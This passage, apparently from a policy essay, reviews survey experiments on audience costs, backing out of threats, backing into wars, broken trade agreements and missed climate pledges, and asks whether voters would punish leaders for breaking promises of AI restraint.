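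Neither criticism eliminates the penalty. A president facing an election has reason to fear an 11- or 12-point drop in approval whether voters are angry about dishonesty, belligerence or bad judgement. But the reason for their anger matters when predicting how they would react to a different kind of broken promise. A president who broke a promise of AI restraint and gained a large lead would look inconsistent but, to many voters, very competent. If Nomikos and Sambanis are right that competence matters more to voters than consistency, this president would face a much smaller penalty than one who abandoned a threat.

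### Trump and partisan loyalty

These experiments mostly described an unnamed president, but real presidents have loyal supporters. Donald Trump once said that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters, and supporters that loyal might also forgive an empty threat. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether partisans would punish him for one. They ran their experiment during the transition after the 2016 election and varied whether the leader was Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President".

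Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. Respondents also punished backing out of a threat in much the same way whichever leader they read about, although both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing out was in America's interest. Partisan loyalty therefore did not protect Trump from the penalty, at least before he took office, when he had no record as president and his supporters had not yet spent years defending his reversals.

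Republicans and Democrats can penalize Trump equally for backing out even if far more Republicans approve of him. Suppose that 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats approve of him when he stays out of a conflict, and that backing out lowers each figure by 15 points. The audience cost is the same in both parties, but most of the Democrats who turned against him would never have voted for him. The Republicans matter more to his re-election, and many of them might disapprove of how he handled one crisis and still prefer him to any Democrat.

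### The same experiments in other countries

The United States threatens to use force abroad more often than most countries, so Americans might be unusually sensitive to empty threats. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They used comparable surveys in all seven countries and registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to report only the successes.

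All four results generalised well, and further analysis suggested this was because different people reacted to the stories in fairly similar ways. The supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, reports that support among 2,004 Brazilians fell by more than ten times the standard error, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. A separate American replication in summer 2021, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), again found a penalty for backing out, but none for leaders who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it.

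These studies make it hard to dismiss the basic gap as an accident of one survey or a peculiarity of Americans. But replications that use the same story also share its ambiguities, so a large gap in Brazil does not show whether Brazilians were punishing inconsistency or incompetence.

None of those seven countries is an autocracy, and any agreement to restrain AI would depend heavily on China. Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves between 2014 and 2015. The first two waves used Tomz's story, with the Chinese government in place of the American president. Their results below show the increase in disapproval compared with a government that stayed out.

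| How far the leader went before backing out | United States (Tomz) | China (Li and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal threat | 16 points | 12 points |
| Show of force | 16 points | 7.5 points |
| Fighting without casualties | 23 points | 6.8 points |
| Fighting with casualties | 32 points | 13 points |

A broken verbal threat annoyed Chinese respondents almost as much as it did Americans, although the effect was much smaller in the first wave than in the second, and the first-wave result alone could have been chance. Americans were angrier when the abandoned crisis was more serious, while Chinese respondents seem to have given their government some credit for using its military at all. The Chinese government also lost fewer supporters, because most of the additional disapproval of its broken verbal threats came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. In the United States, most of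 it came from people who would otherwise have approved.

Li and Chen worried that the story did not suit China, which officially opposes intervention in other countries. For the third wave they wrote a new story, in which the United Nations asks for peacekeepers to deal with a humanitarian crisis. The Chinese government stays neutral, promises troops and sends them, promises troops and never sends them, or sends troops but withdraws them early. The mission fails in all four versions.

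Disapproval was nearly the same whether the government stayed neutral or kept its promise. It was 7 points higher when the government never sent the troops, and 10 points higher when it withdrew them. This is cleaner evidence of an inconsistency cost than the invasion story gives. Respondents did not object to the government getting involved, so belligerence cannot explain the result, and the mission failed whatever the government did. The peacekeeping story is also closer to an AI agreement than a threat of war is, because the government breaks a promise to cooperate. But breaking this promise saves money and avoids risk, and does not bring China any large advantage.

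When those who disapproved of the broken promise explained why, 62% mentioned China's reputation and credibility. Another 19% said the failed mission would hurt Chinese interests, and 13% thought China had a duty to help. The researchers also asked everyone in the third wave whether countries need to honour their commitments. Of the 2,017 people who gave usable answers, 78% said they must, 17% said it depends on the situation, and 5% said national interests come before everything else. One respondent wrote that promises mean nothing to a strong country, since the United States breaks its own and remains powerful.

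Chinese citizens cannot vote their leader out, so it is unclear how much their disapproval would hurt him. In the first wave, 52% of those who disapproved said they would forward critical posts online, 23% said they would write their own, and 24% said they would do nothing. Li and Chen suspect that leaders pay attention to such posts because online anger can turn into protests. They also cite research showing that Chinese censors at the time tolerated much criticism but not posts that might set off collective action, so the state was most likely to suppress disapproval when it might lead to real punishment.

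Weeks expected party insiders, not the public, to hold a leader like Xi to his word. The survey offers slight evidence against this, since disapproval of a government that backed out rose by 6 points among Communist Party members and 11 points among everyone else. But most of the party's tens of millions of members have no more say over foreign policy than non-members, so we can learn very little from their answers about the senior officials who could remove a leader.

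### Limits of vignette experiments

Respondents know that the crisis is imaginary and that no soldiers will die and nobody's taxes will go up. They may therefore answer according to a general principle, such as that leaders should keep their word, even if they would abandon that principle when following it meant a real loss. This is a particular danger with promises of AI restraint, because the reason to abandon the principle would be a very large military or economic gain that few people can picture clearly.

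Some critics also suspect that respondents guess what researchers want to hear and answer accordingly. The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson tested this by telling participants what result an experiment was supposed to produce, sometimes giving different groups opposite expectations. Across five surveys and more than 12,000 people, they found no evidence that participants changed their answers to match. This makes it less likely that a wish to please researchers produced the audience-cost results, although people can still misjudge their own future reactions.

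The experiments also ensure that every respondent knows about the broken promise. Trager and Vavreck listed the facts of the story at the top of each page of questions so that respondents would not forget them. In their story, only a week passed between the president's statement and the invasion. Outside a survey, voters may miss a promise about AI, or forget it before the leader breaks it. A reporter might remind them, but the leader's party would offer its own version of events at the same time. Trager and Vavreck acknowledged that a real president would have less precise control over the penalty than their results suggest, because of how opponents and journalists present a crisis.

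The Chinese respondents had volunteered for an online market research panel and tended to be younger, better educated and more urban than China's population. Random assignment still makes the comparison between experimental groups fair, but the gap between them could differ among older people in the countryside.

Survey respondents rate how a leader handled a single crisis, while voters choose between candidates based on everything they care about. If one in eight of the people behind Tomz's 16-point gap also changed their vote, the president would lose 2 points, enough to decide a close election but not most others. Trager and Vavreck treat approval as a reasonable guide to a president's electoral prospects, but they also cite a 2004 study that found democratic leaders stayed in office no longer after winning a war than after losing one. Because leaders choose which wars to fight, that study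 cannot prove that voters are indifferent to the outcome. The survey experiments also cannot prove that a large drop in approval would make a leader lose the next election.

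## Experiments on leaders who break promises to stay out

A promise of AI restraint commits a leader to hold back, unlike a threat, which commits a leader to act. Of the broken promises that researchers have tested, the closest parallel is a promise to stay out of a war. Joining the war after making that promise is called "backing in." A leader who backs in, like a president who builds a forbidden AI system, uses a power that he or she had promised not to use. Neither looks weak for doing so, and voters may well like the result. But when a leader abandons a threat, voters can object to the leader doing nothing while an invader wins, as well as to the broken word.

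Three differences between the cases suggest that voters would punish a leader less for breaking a reassurance promise about AI than for backing in. Entering a war puts soldiers in danger, while building an AI system may appear to risk nothing. Voters can see a war on the news but might never hear about the system. And a promise to stay out of a war mainly reassures the country's own citizens, whereas a reassurance promise about AI is meant for a rival.

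### Approval of presidents who kept or broke their word

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) extended the invasion story that Tomz had used to measure the penalty for empty threats. Levy, McKoy and colleagues surveyed 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Every respondent read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and others that the president had threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent the military or did not.

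Some of the presidents who changed course had an excuse, because they had received new information about whether getting involved was in America's interest and military experts agreed with the new decision. The story did not mention casualties or who won, and it avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down". Each of the six groups had about 370 people.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
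|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US will stay out | Sent the military (backed in) | 41% | 51% |
| The US will fight if the attack continues | Sent the military (went in) | 53% | Not tested |
| The US will fight if the attack continues | Stayed out (backed out) | 29% | 65% |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for backing in by comparing the two presidents who fought without citing new information. Approval was 53% for the one who had threatened to fight and 41% for the one who had promised to stay out. Both took the same action, so the 12-point gap, called the inconsistency cost, must come from what they had said beforehand. The same comparison between the two presidents who stayed out gives an inconsistency cost of 22 points for backing out.

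The 12 points may overstate how much voters dislike a broken promise, because the president with 53% approval had carried out a threat, and some respondents may have given credit for that. A better comparison would be a president who said nothing and then fought. If that president had 48% approval, only 7 points would be a penalty for breaking a promise, and the other 5 would be a reward for carrying out a threat. Levy and colleagues acknowledged that voters might react differently to a president who had stayed silent, but they did not include one.

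### Whether the promise binds

A president who has already promised to stay out cannot go back and threaten war instead, so the remaining choice is to keep the promise, with 51% approval, or break it, with 41%. Breaking it therefore lowers approval by 10 points. This differs from the inconsistency cost, which compares approval of the same action after different promises.

The inconsistency cost (12 points) and the president's overall loss (10 points) are close here only because respondents had no strong preference between staying out and fighting. The president who promised to stay out and did so was about as popular (51%) as the one who threatened to fight and did so (53%). This policy effect of about 2 points in favour of fighting accounts for the difference between the inconsistency cost and the overall loss.

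The result could be very different with a more popular action. Suppose voters liked a new AI system enough that building it had a policy effect of 20 points, and the inconsistency cost was still 12. A president who had promised not to build the system would gain 8 points by breaking the promise. The promise would not bind the president, even though voters would sincerely dislike the inconsistency and would say so in a poll asking whether leaders should keep their word.

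The inconsistency cost measures how much difference the promise makes, and the president's own comparison shows whether that difference is enough. A rival deciding whether to believe the president needs to know the result of that comparison. Even a positive result may not make the promise believable, because the president may care about things other than approval. A president who expected the system to make the country safe for a generation might accept losing 10 points of approval.

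The second figure can also be large when the promise has no effect. If voters strongly opposed a war, a president would lose support by joining it whether or not they had promised to stay out. A rival would still have some reason to feel safe, but only as long as public opinion stayed the same.

By the same measure, a threat was a much stronger commitment than a promise to stay out. After threatening to fight, the president had 53% approval for going in and 29% for backing out, a difference of 24 points. A president who wanted to be believed could therefore put more than twice as much approval at risk by making a threat as by making a promise.

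### When the president cites new information

When new information removed the president's reason to keep the promise, approval for backing in rose from 41% to 51%, the same as approval for staying out. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the president might have gained or lost a little approval by breaking the promise, but there is no sign of a penalty large enough to rely on.

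The excuse of new information raised approval by 10 points for a president who backed in, which removed the whole penalty. For a president who backed out, it raised approval by 36 points, which more than removed the penalty and made that president the most popular of the six. Levy and colleagues correctly emphasised that approval rose more for backing out, but this could give the mistaken impression that a promise to stay out is harder to escape than a threat.

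The experiment probably makes the promise look more binding than it would be in this situation. The president who broke the promise after receiving new information had 51% approval, and the fair comparison is with a president who received the same information and kept the promise. No respondent read about such a president. If experts agreed that the country ought to fight, that president's approval would probably have been below 51%. Respondents in Nomikos and Sambanis's experiment likewise thought less of a president who stayed out when advisers expected success.

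The president in the opening example has this kind of excuse. The advisers' report that the system has become feasible counts as new information, and the president can say that experts support the change. In a smaller follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the excuse separately. New intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, with intelligence working slightly better. A president might therefore be able to reduce the penalty by citing only a classified report, which voters could not check.

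The story presented the new information as fact, so respondents had no reason to doubt it. In real life, an opposition party could say that the president had wanted the system all along, or that the experts were hand-picked. The 10-point recovery therefore better reflects how much an excuse helps when voters believe it than how much support a president could count on regaining.

### Why backing in cost less than backing out

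Levy and colleagues also asked respondents whether the president was competent, whether the episode had hurt America's reputation, and whether other countries would believe the president's future threats and promises.

Compared with staying out, backing out raised the share of people who gave the negative answer by more than 30 percentage points on all three questions. Backing in had as large a negative effect only on the last question. Compared with going in as threatened, it raised the share who thought the president incompetent by just 8 points and had little effect on views of America's reputation.

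This fits Smith's argument about competence, because a president who joins a war after promising not to has not obviously misjudged anyone. The weak effect on reputation may partly reflect how respondents understand the word. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may take a country's reputation in security matters to mean its willingness to fight, which backing in does not damage.

The credibility result is less encouraging for those who hope voters will enforce promises for the sake of their country's credibility. Many respondents recognised that other countries would trust the United States less, yet approval fell by only 12 points. Some of them must have found the loss of trust acceptable or not held it against the president. If voters react to a broken reassurance promise in the same way, they could understand how it would harm future agreements and still forgive the leader who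 broke it.

Respondents also gave a president who backed in more benefit of the doubt than one who backed out. Levy and colleagues asked people who had not read about any new information whether they thought the president had received some. Those who read about backing in were 8 percentage points more likely to say yes. They may have assumed that a president who had wanted to avoid a war would not join it without a good reason. The 41% figure therefore already reflects some of the effect of an excuse, even though the president had not given one.

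The wording of the promise may have helped too. The threat specified that a continued attack would trigger it, while the promise was simply that the United States would stay out. Levy and colleagues thought that respondents probably read the promise as meaning "at this time". If so, a president who later joined the war would not clearly have broken it.

### Quek's case for reassurance

Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, was more optimistic about promises to stay out. His 2017 paper "Type II Audience Costs" distinguished the traditional penalty for abandoning a threat (type I) from the penalty for entering a conflict after promising not to fight (type II). In his experiment, voters again punished the leader who broke the promise. According to the abstract in HKU's *Faculty members*, the penalty consists of an inconsistency cost and the loss of a "nonbelligerence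 dividend", the extra support a leader receives for not fighting.

Splitting the penalty like this shows why a promise to stay out could bind a leader more tightly than the penalty for inconsistency alone suggests. Suppose a leader loses 12 points for breaking a promise and another 8 because voters prefer peace. A leader who goes to war after promising not to then loses 20 points.

Quek argued that type II costs reverse some of the objections to ordinary audience costs. One of these may be Kertzer and Brutger's point that some voters punish the threat itself because they dislike belligerence. Such voters weaken a threat, since a leader who carries it out will annoy them further. But they strengthen a promise to stay out, because if the leader breaks it, they will punish both the decision to go to war and the inconsistency.

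This only helps if voters prefer peace. Respondents in the experiment by Levy and colleagues approved slightly more of a president who threatened to fight and did than of one who stayed out. A promise of AI restraint would also need voters who liked restraint for its own sake. They might like it in a safety promise if they feared the technology. With a reassurance promise that holds their country back while protecting a rival, restraint could easily lower their approval of the leader.

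### A failed replication

In their 2021 replication of the experiment by Levy and colleagues, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, Takei and Paolino found a penalty for backing out but none for backing in. They concluded that researchers may have overstated how much voters care about inconsistency, or that voters may care about it only at some times and in some circumstances. The first explanation would fit Nomikos and Sambanis's argument that most of the penalty for an empty threat is about competence. If voters care little about inconsistency itself, backing out would still be unpopular because it makes the president look incompetent, but backing in would not be, which is roughly what Takei and Paolino found.

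Either conclusion would be bad for promises of AI restraint. A leader who hopes to reassure a rival needs voters to punish a broken promise even years later, in circumstances nobody can foresee when making the promise. If voters punish broken promises only some of the time, the rival would have to guess whether they would do so when the system becomes feasible.

### Neutrality over Taiwan

*Public Opinions in the Philippines about a Taiwan Crisis* (Bernardo and Nguyen Cao, 2026) reports on a September 2025 survey of 1,200 people in the Philippines about a more realistic crisis. In the story, China invades Taiwan, and the United States calls on others to join forces with it. Respondents rated a Philippine president's decision to stay out or to join the Americans, and then explained their ratings. The researchers published the explanations while still analysing the ratings, so the survey does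 not yet show whether a president would lose support by intervening. The ratings on their own could not isolate an inconsistency cost, because they compare different actions.

The reasons Filipinos gave for supporting intervention might offset voters' dislike of a broken promise of neutrality. The most common was their country's alliance with the United States. Many thought the alliance obliged them to fight alongside the Americans, even though the Philippines has no formal duty to defend Taiwan. Others saw Taiwan as a fellow victim of Chinese bullying, and one mentioned the Filipinos who work there.

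When the survey asked the same people for their general thoughts on the Taiwan conflict, most also expressed fear of war and escalation, and many wanted to avoid taking sides. Opponents of intervention mentioned the economy and China's much greater strength. A pollster who asked only about neutrality might overestimate how much a president would lose by abandoning it, because people can sincerely favour restraint in general and still see good reasons to drop it in a particular crisis.

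### Promises as foreign observers see them

Most of these studies asked voters to judge a leader of their own country. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) instead surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024 about promises by China and Japan. Each respondent read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s and blamed the other for it. Half also read that the buildup could be seen as a breach of an earlier commitment, either China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. All respondents then said how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in the future.

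| Country that built up its military | Would believe it, commitment not mentioned | Would believe it, commitment mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| China | 31% | 13% |
| Japan | 84% | 79% |

Mentioning the broken commitment lowered China's credibility by 18 points and Japan's by only 5, which could have been chance. On the full four-point scale, Japan's drop was clearer but still less than half as large as China's. Because the buildup was the same with and without the reminder, these drops come from the commitment and not from fear of the weapons. In this respect, the design comes closer to measuring the inconsistency cost than the Taiwan survey does.

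But the penalty was narrow. Takei also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, whether the United States should work with the government concerned, and whether they trusted that government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results showed a significant loss, and China did not clearly suffer more than Japan on any of these questions. Americans believed China less, but their willingness to work with its government was practically unchanged.

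Patell and Guest cite this experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. It is useful evidence about foreign audiences, but it did not test whether Chinese or Japanese citizens would punish their own leaders. If anything, the results give a reason to doubt that they would. Americans were more forgiving of an ally than of a rival, perhaps because they thought Japan's buildup would help to protect them, and voters judging their own government may be more forgiving still. The experiment also did not test whether other countries believe a promise more readily because breaking it would damage the reputation of the country that made it.

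Many respondents seem to have been confused by what they read. Takei asked them afterwards whether the story had mentioned each country's commitment, and only 17% of those who read about China's broken commitment passed the check. Some said they were unsure whether "committed" referred to the earlier promise or to China's present behaviour. Excluding everyone who failed gave similar results, but it left only 65 people in the group that read about China's broken commitment.

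### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement between the two American experiments on backing in. Levy and colleagues estimated the penalty for inconsistency at 12 points, but their data were compatible with anything from 4 to 19. If the true figure is near 4, an experiment with about 370 people in each group would usually fail to detect it. In that case, the penalty is real but small, and chance raised the original study's estimate somewhat and lowered the replication's.

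Differences between the samples are a less convincing explanation. Levy and colleagues recruited their respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. These respondents were much younger than the population (86% were under 44) and more educated (47% had a degree, compared with 30% of American adults). But the results were similar for men and women and for people with more and less education. The penalty for backing out also appeared in both 2014 and 2021, so a difference between the samples could explain the results only if it affected reactions to broken promises but not to broken threats.

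The replication took place while American troops were leaving Afghanistan after twenty years, which could matter if Americans had changed their minds about war since the first survey. But a public tired of war should think less of any president who starts one, whether or not that president had promised to stay out, so the gap in approval between going in and backing in would remain. The gap would close only if voters had become more tolerant of broken promises in particular, or more willing to assume that the president had a good reason.

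Alliances could also make voters in some countries more forgiving, as the reasons Filipinos gave for supporting intervention suggest. A leader who abandons neutrality to help the United States breaks one commitment but appears to honour another, and voters may care more about the second. This does not explain the American replication, because it did not describe the invaded country as an ally. But it could apply to AI. If the United States asked Japan or Britain to join a military AI project that their governments had promised to avoid, their leaders could defend breaking the promise as loyalty to an ally.

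The vagueness of the promise may explain why the result is so fragile, though it cannot by itself explain why the same story gave different results in 2014 and 2021. When a president says only that the country will stay out, respondents must decide how long the promise lasts and what would justify breaking it, and their answers may change from one year to the next. Trager and Vavreck found that a more specific threat carried a larger penalty, and the same could be true of promises. Takei's results suggest that vagueness does not always protect a government, since "peaceful rise" is very vague and China still lost credibility. But respondents in that experiment read that China might have broken its word, so they did not have to work this out for themselves.

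Levy and colleagues proposed testing a range of promises, from "we will not intervene at this time" to "under no circumstances will we ever intervene". A leader who used the second wording about an AI system would find it harder to claim that the promise had expired. If a rival built the system first, the leader also could not follow without breaking the promise, so a careful leader has good reason to choose the weaker wording.

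## Whether voters care about the promise or the policy

The Americans who read about a president joining a war after promising to stay out had no strong preference about whether to fight, so their opinions of the war itself had little effect on the results. Voters often care far more than these respondents did about what a government does. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) set out to compare the effect of such policy preferences with voters' disapproval of a leader for breaking an international agreement.

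Kenya is a real example of a strong policy effect. It joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. Chaudoin's 2012 working paper of the same title cites a January 2012 poll in which 82% of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the six, compared with 44% in the Central region, where some of the accused were popular. The treaty bound the whole country, so the difference probably reflects what people thought of the accused.

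### A tariff that breaks an agreement

To measure the two separately, Chaudoin surveyed Americans online in May and June 2012 about a fictional company, Arena Inc., which made metal brackets for the construction industry. A European firm had started selling similar brackets more cheaply. All respondents read that Arena would have to lay off workers if builders bought the foreign brackets, and that the president then restricted imports.

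Before learning of the president's decision, some respondents also read an argument against the restrictions. One version was that the restrictions would violate free trade agreements with Europe, which would sue at the World Trade Organization. Another was that builders would have to pay more for brackets and lay off workers of their own. A third, the placebo, was simply that the restrictions would do more harm than good.

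Approval of the president was 68.8% among people who read no counterargument and 58.0% among those who read about the broken agreements. Neither the builders' layoffs (67.5%) nor the placebo (64.5%) made a clear difference. On average, Americans seemed to mind a broken agreement more than lost jobs, but there were large differences between people with different views on trade.

| Should the government encourage international trade? | Approval, agreement not mentioned | Approval, agreement broken | Drop |
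|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 points |
| No opinion either way | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 points |
| No, discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 points |

Free traders already had a reason to dislike the restrictions, and protectionists liked them too much to care about an agreement. The drops in both groups were small enough to be due to chance. People with no opinion on trade reacted more than twice as strongly. Chaudoin concluded that voters' preferences constrain leaders more than promises do.

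The evidence that policy matters is stronger than the evidence that only undecided people care about promises. Protectionists and free traders were 38 points apart before anyone mentioned an agreement, which is more than three times the average penalty for breaking one. But a rough calculation from Chaudoin's figures suggests that chance could explain why undecided people reacted more than the others. The placebo lowered approval among undecided people by about 8 points, so they may have been responding partly to hearing any objection.

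In a follow-up survey that July, Chaudoin tried to create a policy preference instead of asking about it. Half of the respondents first answered questions that linked foreign trade to unemployment. The broken agreement lowered approval by 10 points among people who had not answered these questions, but by only 2 points among those who had. Chaudoin expected this difference. But questions meant to turn people against imports should also have made the restrictions more popular, and when the agreement was not mentioned, approval was lower among the people who had answered them.

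Another follow-up, with about 500 respondents, tested why people objected. Approval fell by 10 to 12 points whether respondents read that America would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, or that the restrictions would be illegal. Fear of retaliation could therefore account for part of what looks like a dislike of broken promises. Voters would fear retaliation less if their country held a decisive strategic advantage.

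Chaudoin did not test a scenario in which the president honoured the agreement and let Arena lay off its workers, so we can't tell from the results whether breaking the agreement was a political mistake. Even among people who knew about the violation, 58% approved of the president, and a president who honoured the agreement might have been less popular.

### Missed climate targets

Climate pledges resemble promises of AI restraint more closely than trade agreements do. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions and faces no formal penalty for missing it. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) ran three experiments to test whether American voters would penalize a missed target.

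In the first experiment, in late 2022, 2,013 adults imagined that the United States had pledged to cut its emissions by 65% and then chose between pairs of candidates for president in 2028. The candidates varied at random in party, age, tax policy and nine other traits. Some promised to meet the pledge and avert the worst effects of climate change, while others said they would not meet it, to keep fossil fuels cheap.

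Candidates who rejected the pledge lost 6 points of the vote, a larger loss than from any position on healthcare or immigration. They lost 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly preferred them. Party loyalty limited the loss in general elections, where Democrats still chose their own party's candidate 60% of the time if that candidate rejected the pledge, down from 67% overall. In Democratic primaries, where party loyalty could not protect them, candidates who rejected the pledge lost 14 points.

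These votes are hypothetical, but they are closer to what a politician fears than a drop in approval is. However, the two kinds of candidate differed in their climate policies as well as their attitudes to a promise, so a Democrat who had never heard of the pledge would have had good reason to vote the same way.

The second experiment, with 1,232 adults in April 2022, described a President Smith whose policies either put the country on course to meet its pledge or prevented it from doing so. It also varied whether other big emitters, such as China and Europe, would meet theirs. The table shows average approval of the president on a scale from 0 to 1.

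| | Other countries will meet their pledges | Other countries will miss their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| US will meet its pledge | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| US will miss its pledge | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Missing the pledge lowered approval by 0.45 on average. When other countries were also going to miss theirs, the drop was 0.56 among Democrats, 0.33 among independents and 0.13 among Republicans. Half of the sample were Democrats and 15% were Republicans, so the average probably overstates how strongly the whole electorate would react.

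Smith took office after the United States had made the pledge, so the drop suggests that voters might hold a president to a predecessor's promise. That would help AI pledges survive a change of government. But the drop again combines an inconsistency cost with a policy effect, because a president who misses a climate target has usually done less about the climate.

Casler and colleagues designed a third experiment to deal with this problem. In April 2024, 2,010 adults read that President Smith had increased support for electric vehicles, wind turbines and solar panels. Half also read that, according to independent monitors, these policies made the country much more likely to meet its pledge. This information raised approval from 0.55 to 0.58.

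The effect is less than a tenth of the drop in the second experiment, which suggests that most of that drop was a reaction to climate policy. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the third experiment measured the reward for being likely to keep a promise, and voters may punish a broken promise more than they reward a kept one. Even the small reward may be partly a reaction to policy, since somebody who wants lower emissions would be pleased to hear that the president's policies were working, whatever the country had pledged.

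### How the size of a pledge changes opinion

Offering people the same policies with and without a promise isolates the promise's effect more cleanly. For *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked Americans in late 2018 to choose among three options: cutting emissions by 25%, which would raise a household's energy costs by $32 a month; cutting them by 10%, which would raise those costs by $10 a month; and doing nothing. Some respondents read that the United States had stayed out of the Paris Agreement, while others read that it had joined and pledged cuts of a particular size.

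| US pledge | Prefer 25% cut to no action | Prefer 25% cut to 10% cut | Prefer 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| Cut 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| Cut 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| Cut 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

A pledge to cut 25% raised support for a 25% cut from a minority to a majority when the alternative was a smaller, cheaper cut. The pledge made no difference to the choice between a 10% cut and no action, since both would have broken it. People seem to have judged each policy by whether it kept the pledge.

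Tingley and Tomz warn against pledging too little or too much. Support for the 25% cut was lower after a 10% pledge than with no pledge, because the smaller cut was enough to keep the 10% pledge. Support was also lower after a 30% pledge than after a 25% pledge, because every available policy would break the 30% pledge. Pledging too little was the worse mistake here, since 57% preferred the 25% cut to the smaller one after the 30% pledge, compared with 28% after the 10% pledge.

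The results by party are hard to reconcile with Chaudoin's. The 25% pledge raised support for the 25% cut over no action by 19 points among Republicans, who liked the policy least, and by 10 points among Democrats. If people with settled views ignored promises, Republicans should hardly have moved. But some of them may not have had settled views, since people can belong to a party without having a strong opinion on every issue. The pledge may also have changed what they thought of the policy, if they took it as a sign that the government considered the cuts sensible. They were also choosing what the government should do next, which is easier than turning against a leader who has already given them something they wanted.

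In another version, Tingley and Tomz varied the price of the 25% cut from $16 to $128 a month. The pledge increased support for the cut over no action by 14 or 15 points at every price, so people did not care less about the promise when it became expensive. But they cared more about the expense, and when the alternative was the 10% cut, whether the pledge produced a majority depended on the price. At $64 a month, it raised support for the larger cut from 27% to 63%. At $128, it raised support from 19% to 45%, a large increase but short of a majority.

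The same could happen to a promise of AI restraint as the system it forbids becomes more valuable.

### Shaming a government that does half of what it promised

Voters may not see a partly kept promise as broken unless someone tells them it is. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked 2,884 Americans about a government that had pledged to cut emissions by 25% and then did nothing, cut them by 5%, or made the full cut. Half of the respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

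Without foreign criticism, 17% approved of a government that did nothing, 64% of one that cut emissions by 5%, and 73% of one that kept its pledge. A government could therefore break most of its promise and lose only 9 points of approval. Foreign criticism lowered approval of the 5% cut to 42%, so a government that expected criticism for falling short would gain about 30 points by keeping its word in full. Criticism barely changed approval of a government that had done nothing, probably because its failure was already obvious.

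Shaming lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In later experiments, shaming from countries that were not American allies worked about as well. An apology and a promise to do better reduced the drop in approval from 22 points to 8, while accusing the critics of meddling reduced it only to 16.

A government that wanted to escape a promise of AI restraint might therefore keep part of it, for example by cancelling one military project and continuing two others. Voters might give it most of the credit for restraint until somebody pointed out the two remaining projects. A rival could point them out if it knew about them, but Americans may be less willing to listen to Chinese complaints about American weapons than to Chinese criticism of a missed climate target.

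### A benchmark clear enough to show a breach

Climate targets give critics a definite standard to cite. In 2021, the United States pledged to cut net emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030, and outside monitors can estimate whether it is on course. Casler and colleagues argue that such targets let voters tell which politicians comply without understanding climate policy, but expect vaguer pledges to work less well.

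They looked for signs of this in about 95,000 short clips of television news about climate change. Clips that mentioned Paris were 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "target", "pledge", "meet" or "fail". This is weak evidence that the agreement clarified the debate, because it is hard to discuss an agreement made of pledges and targets without using those words. The experiments are better evidence that a clear line affects voters, but in most of them participants read in the story itself whether the government had kept its pledge.

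Governments may have reasons to leave a target unclear. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, found that ambiguity leads states to pledge cautiously and then comply more often. A good compliance record can therefore be a sign that governments promised little. They also suggest that some states with ambiguous targets would promise more if those targets were clearer.

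An AI promise could be about as clear as a climate target if it limited something countable, such as the computing power used to train a single system. Voters would have no such number for judging a promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions. A promise only to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions might lead voters to see every other military use as acceptable. A government that promised never to use AI in war would probably break that promise in some trivial way within weeks, after which a serious breach would look like just another violation.

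### Rivals who keep their side

In the experiment by Casler and colleagues, a leader who broke an agreement would have gained little by blaming other countries for breaking it too. Missing the pledge lowered approval by 0.49 when other countries were keeping theirs and by 0.42 when they were not, and only independents clearly distinguished between the two situations.

Most people say that their country should act on climate change whatever others do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries in which 79% of respondents took this view and 21% wanted to do only as much as other countries did. In a World Bank poll of 16 mostly developing countries, 86% wanted to act regardless. Tingley and Tomz also found substantial support for punishing polluters through measures such as economic sanctions,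 especially if the polluter was violating a treaty.

Respondents lose nothing by saying their country should act alone, but experiments give some support to the surveys. In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer gave about 6,000 people in China and the United States different information about how other countries were behaving, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Their later experiments, in *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), however, found that other countries' behaviour does affect opinion in some circumstances.

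*They reduce, we reduce*, a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, found more support for climate policies among those who thought other countries were making an effort. That belief could make people more supportive, or people who already support climate policies may be more optimistic about what other countries are doing.

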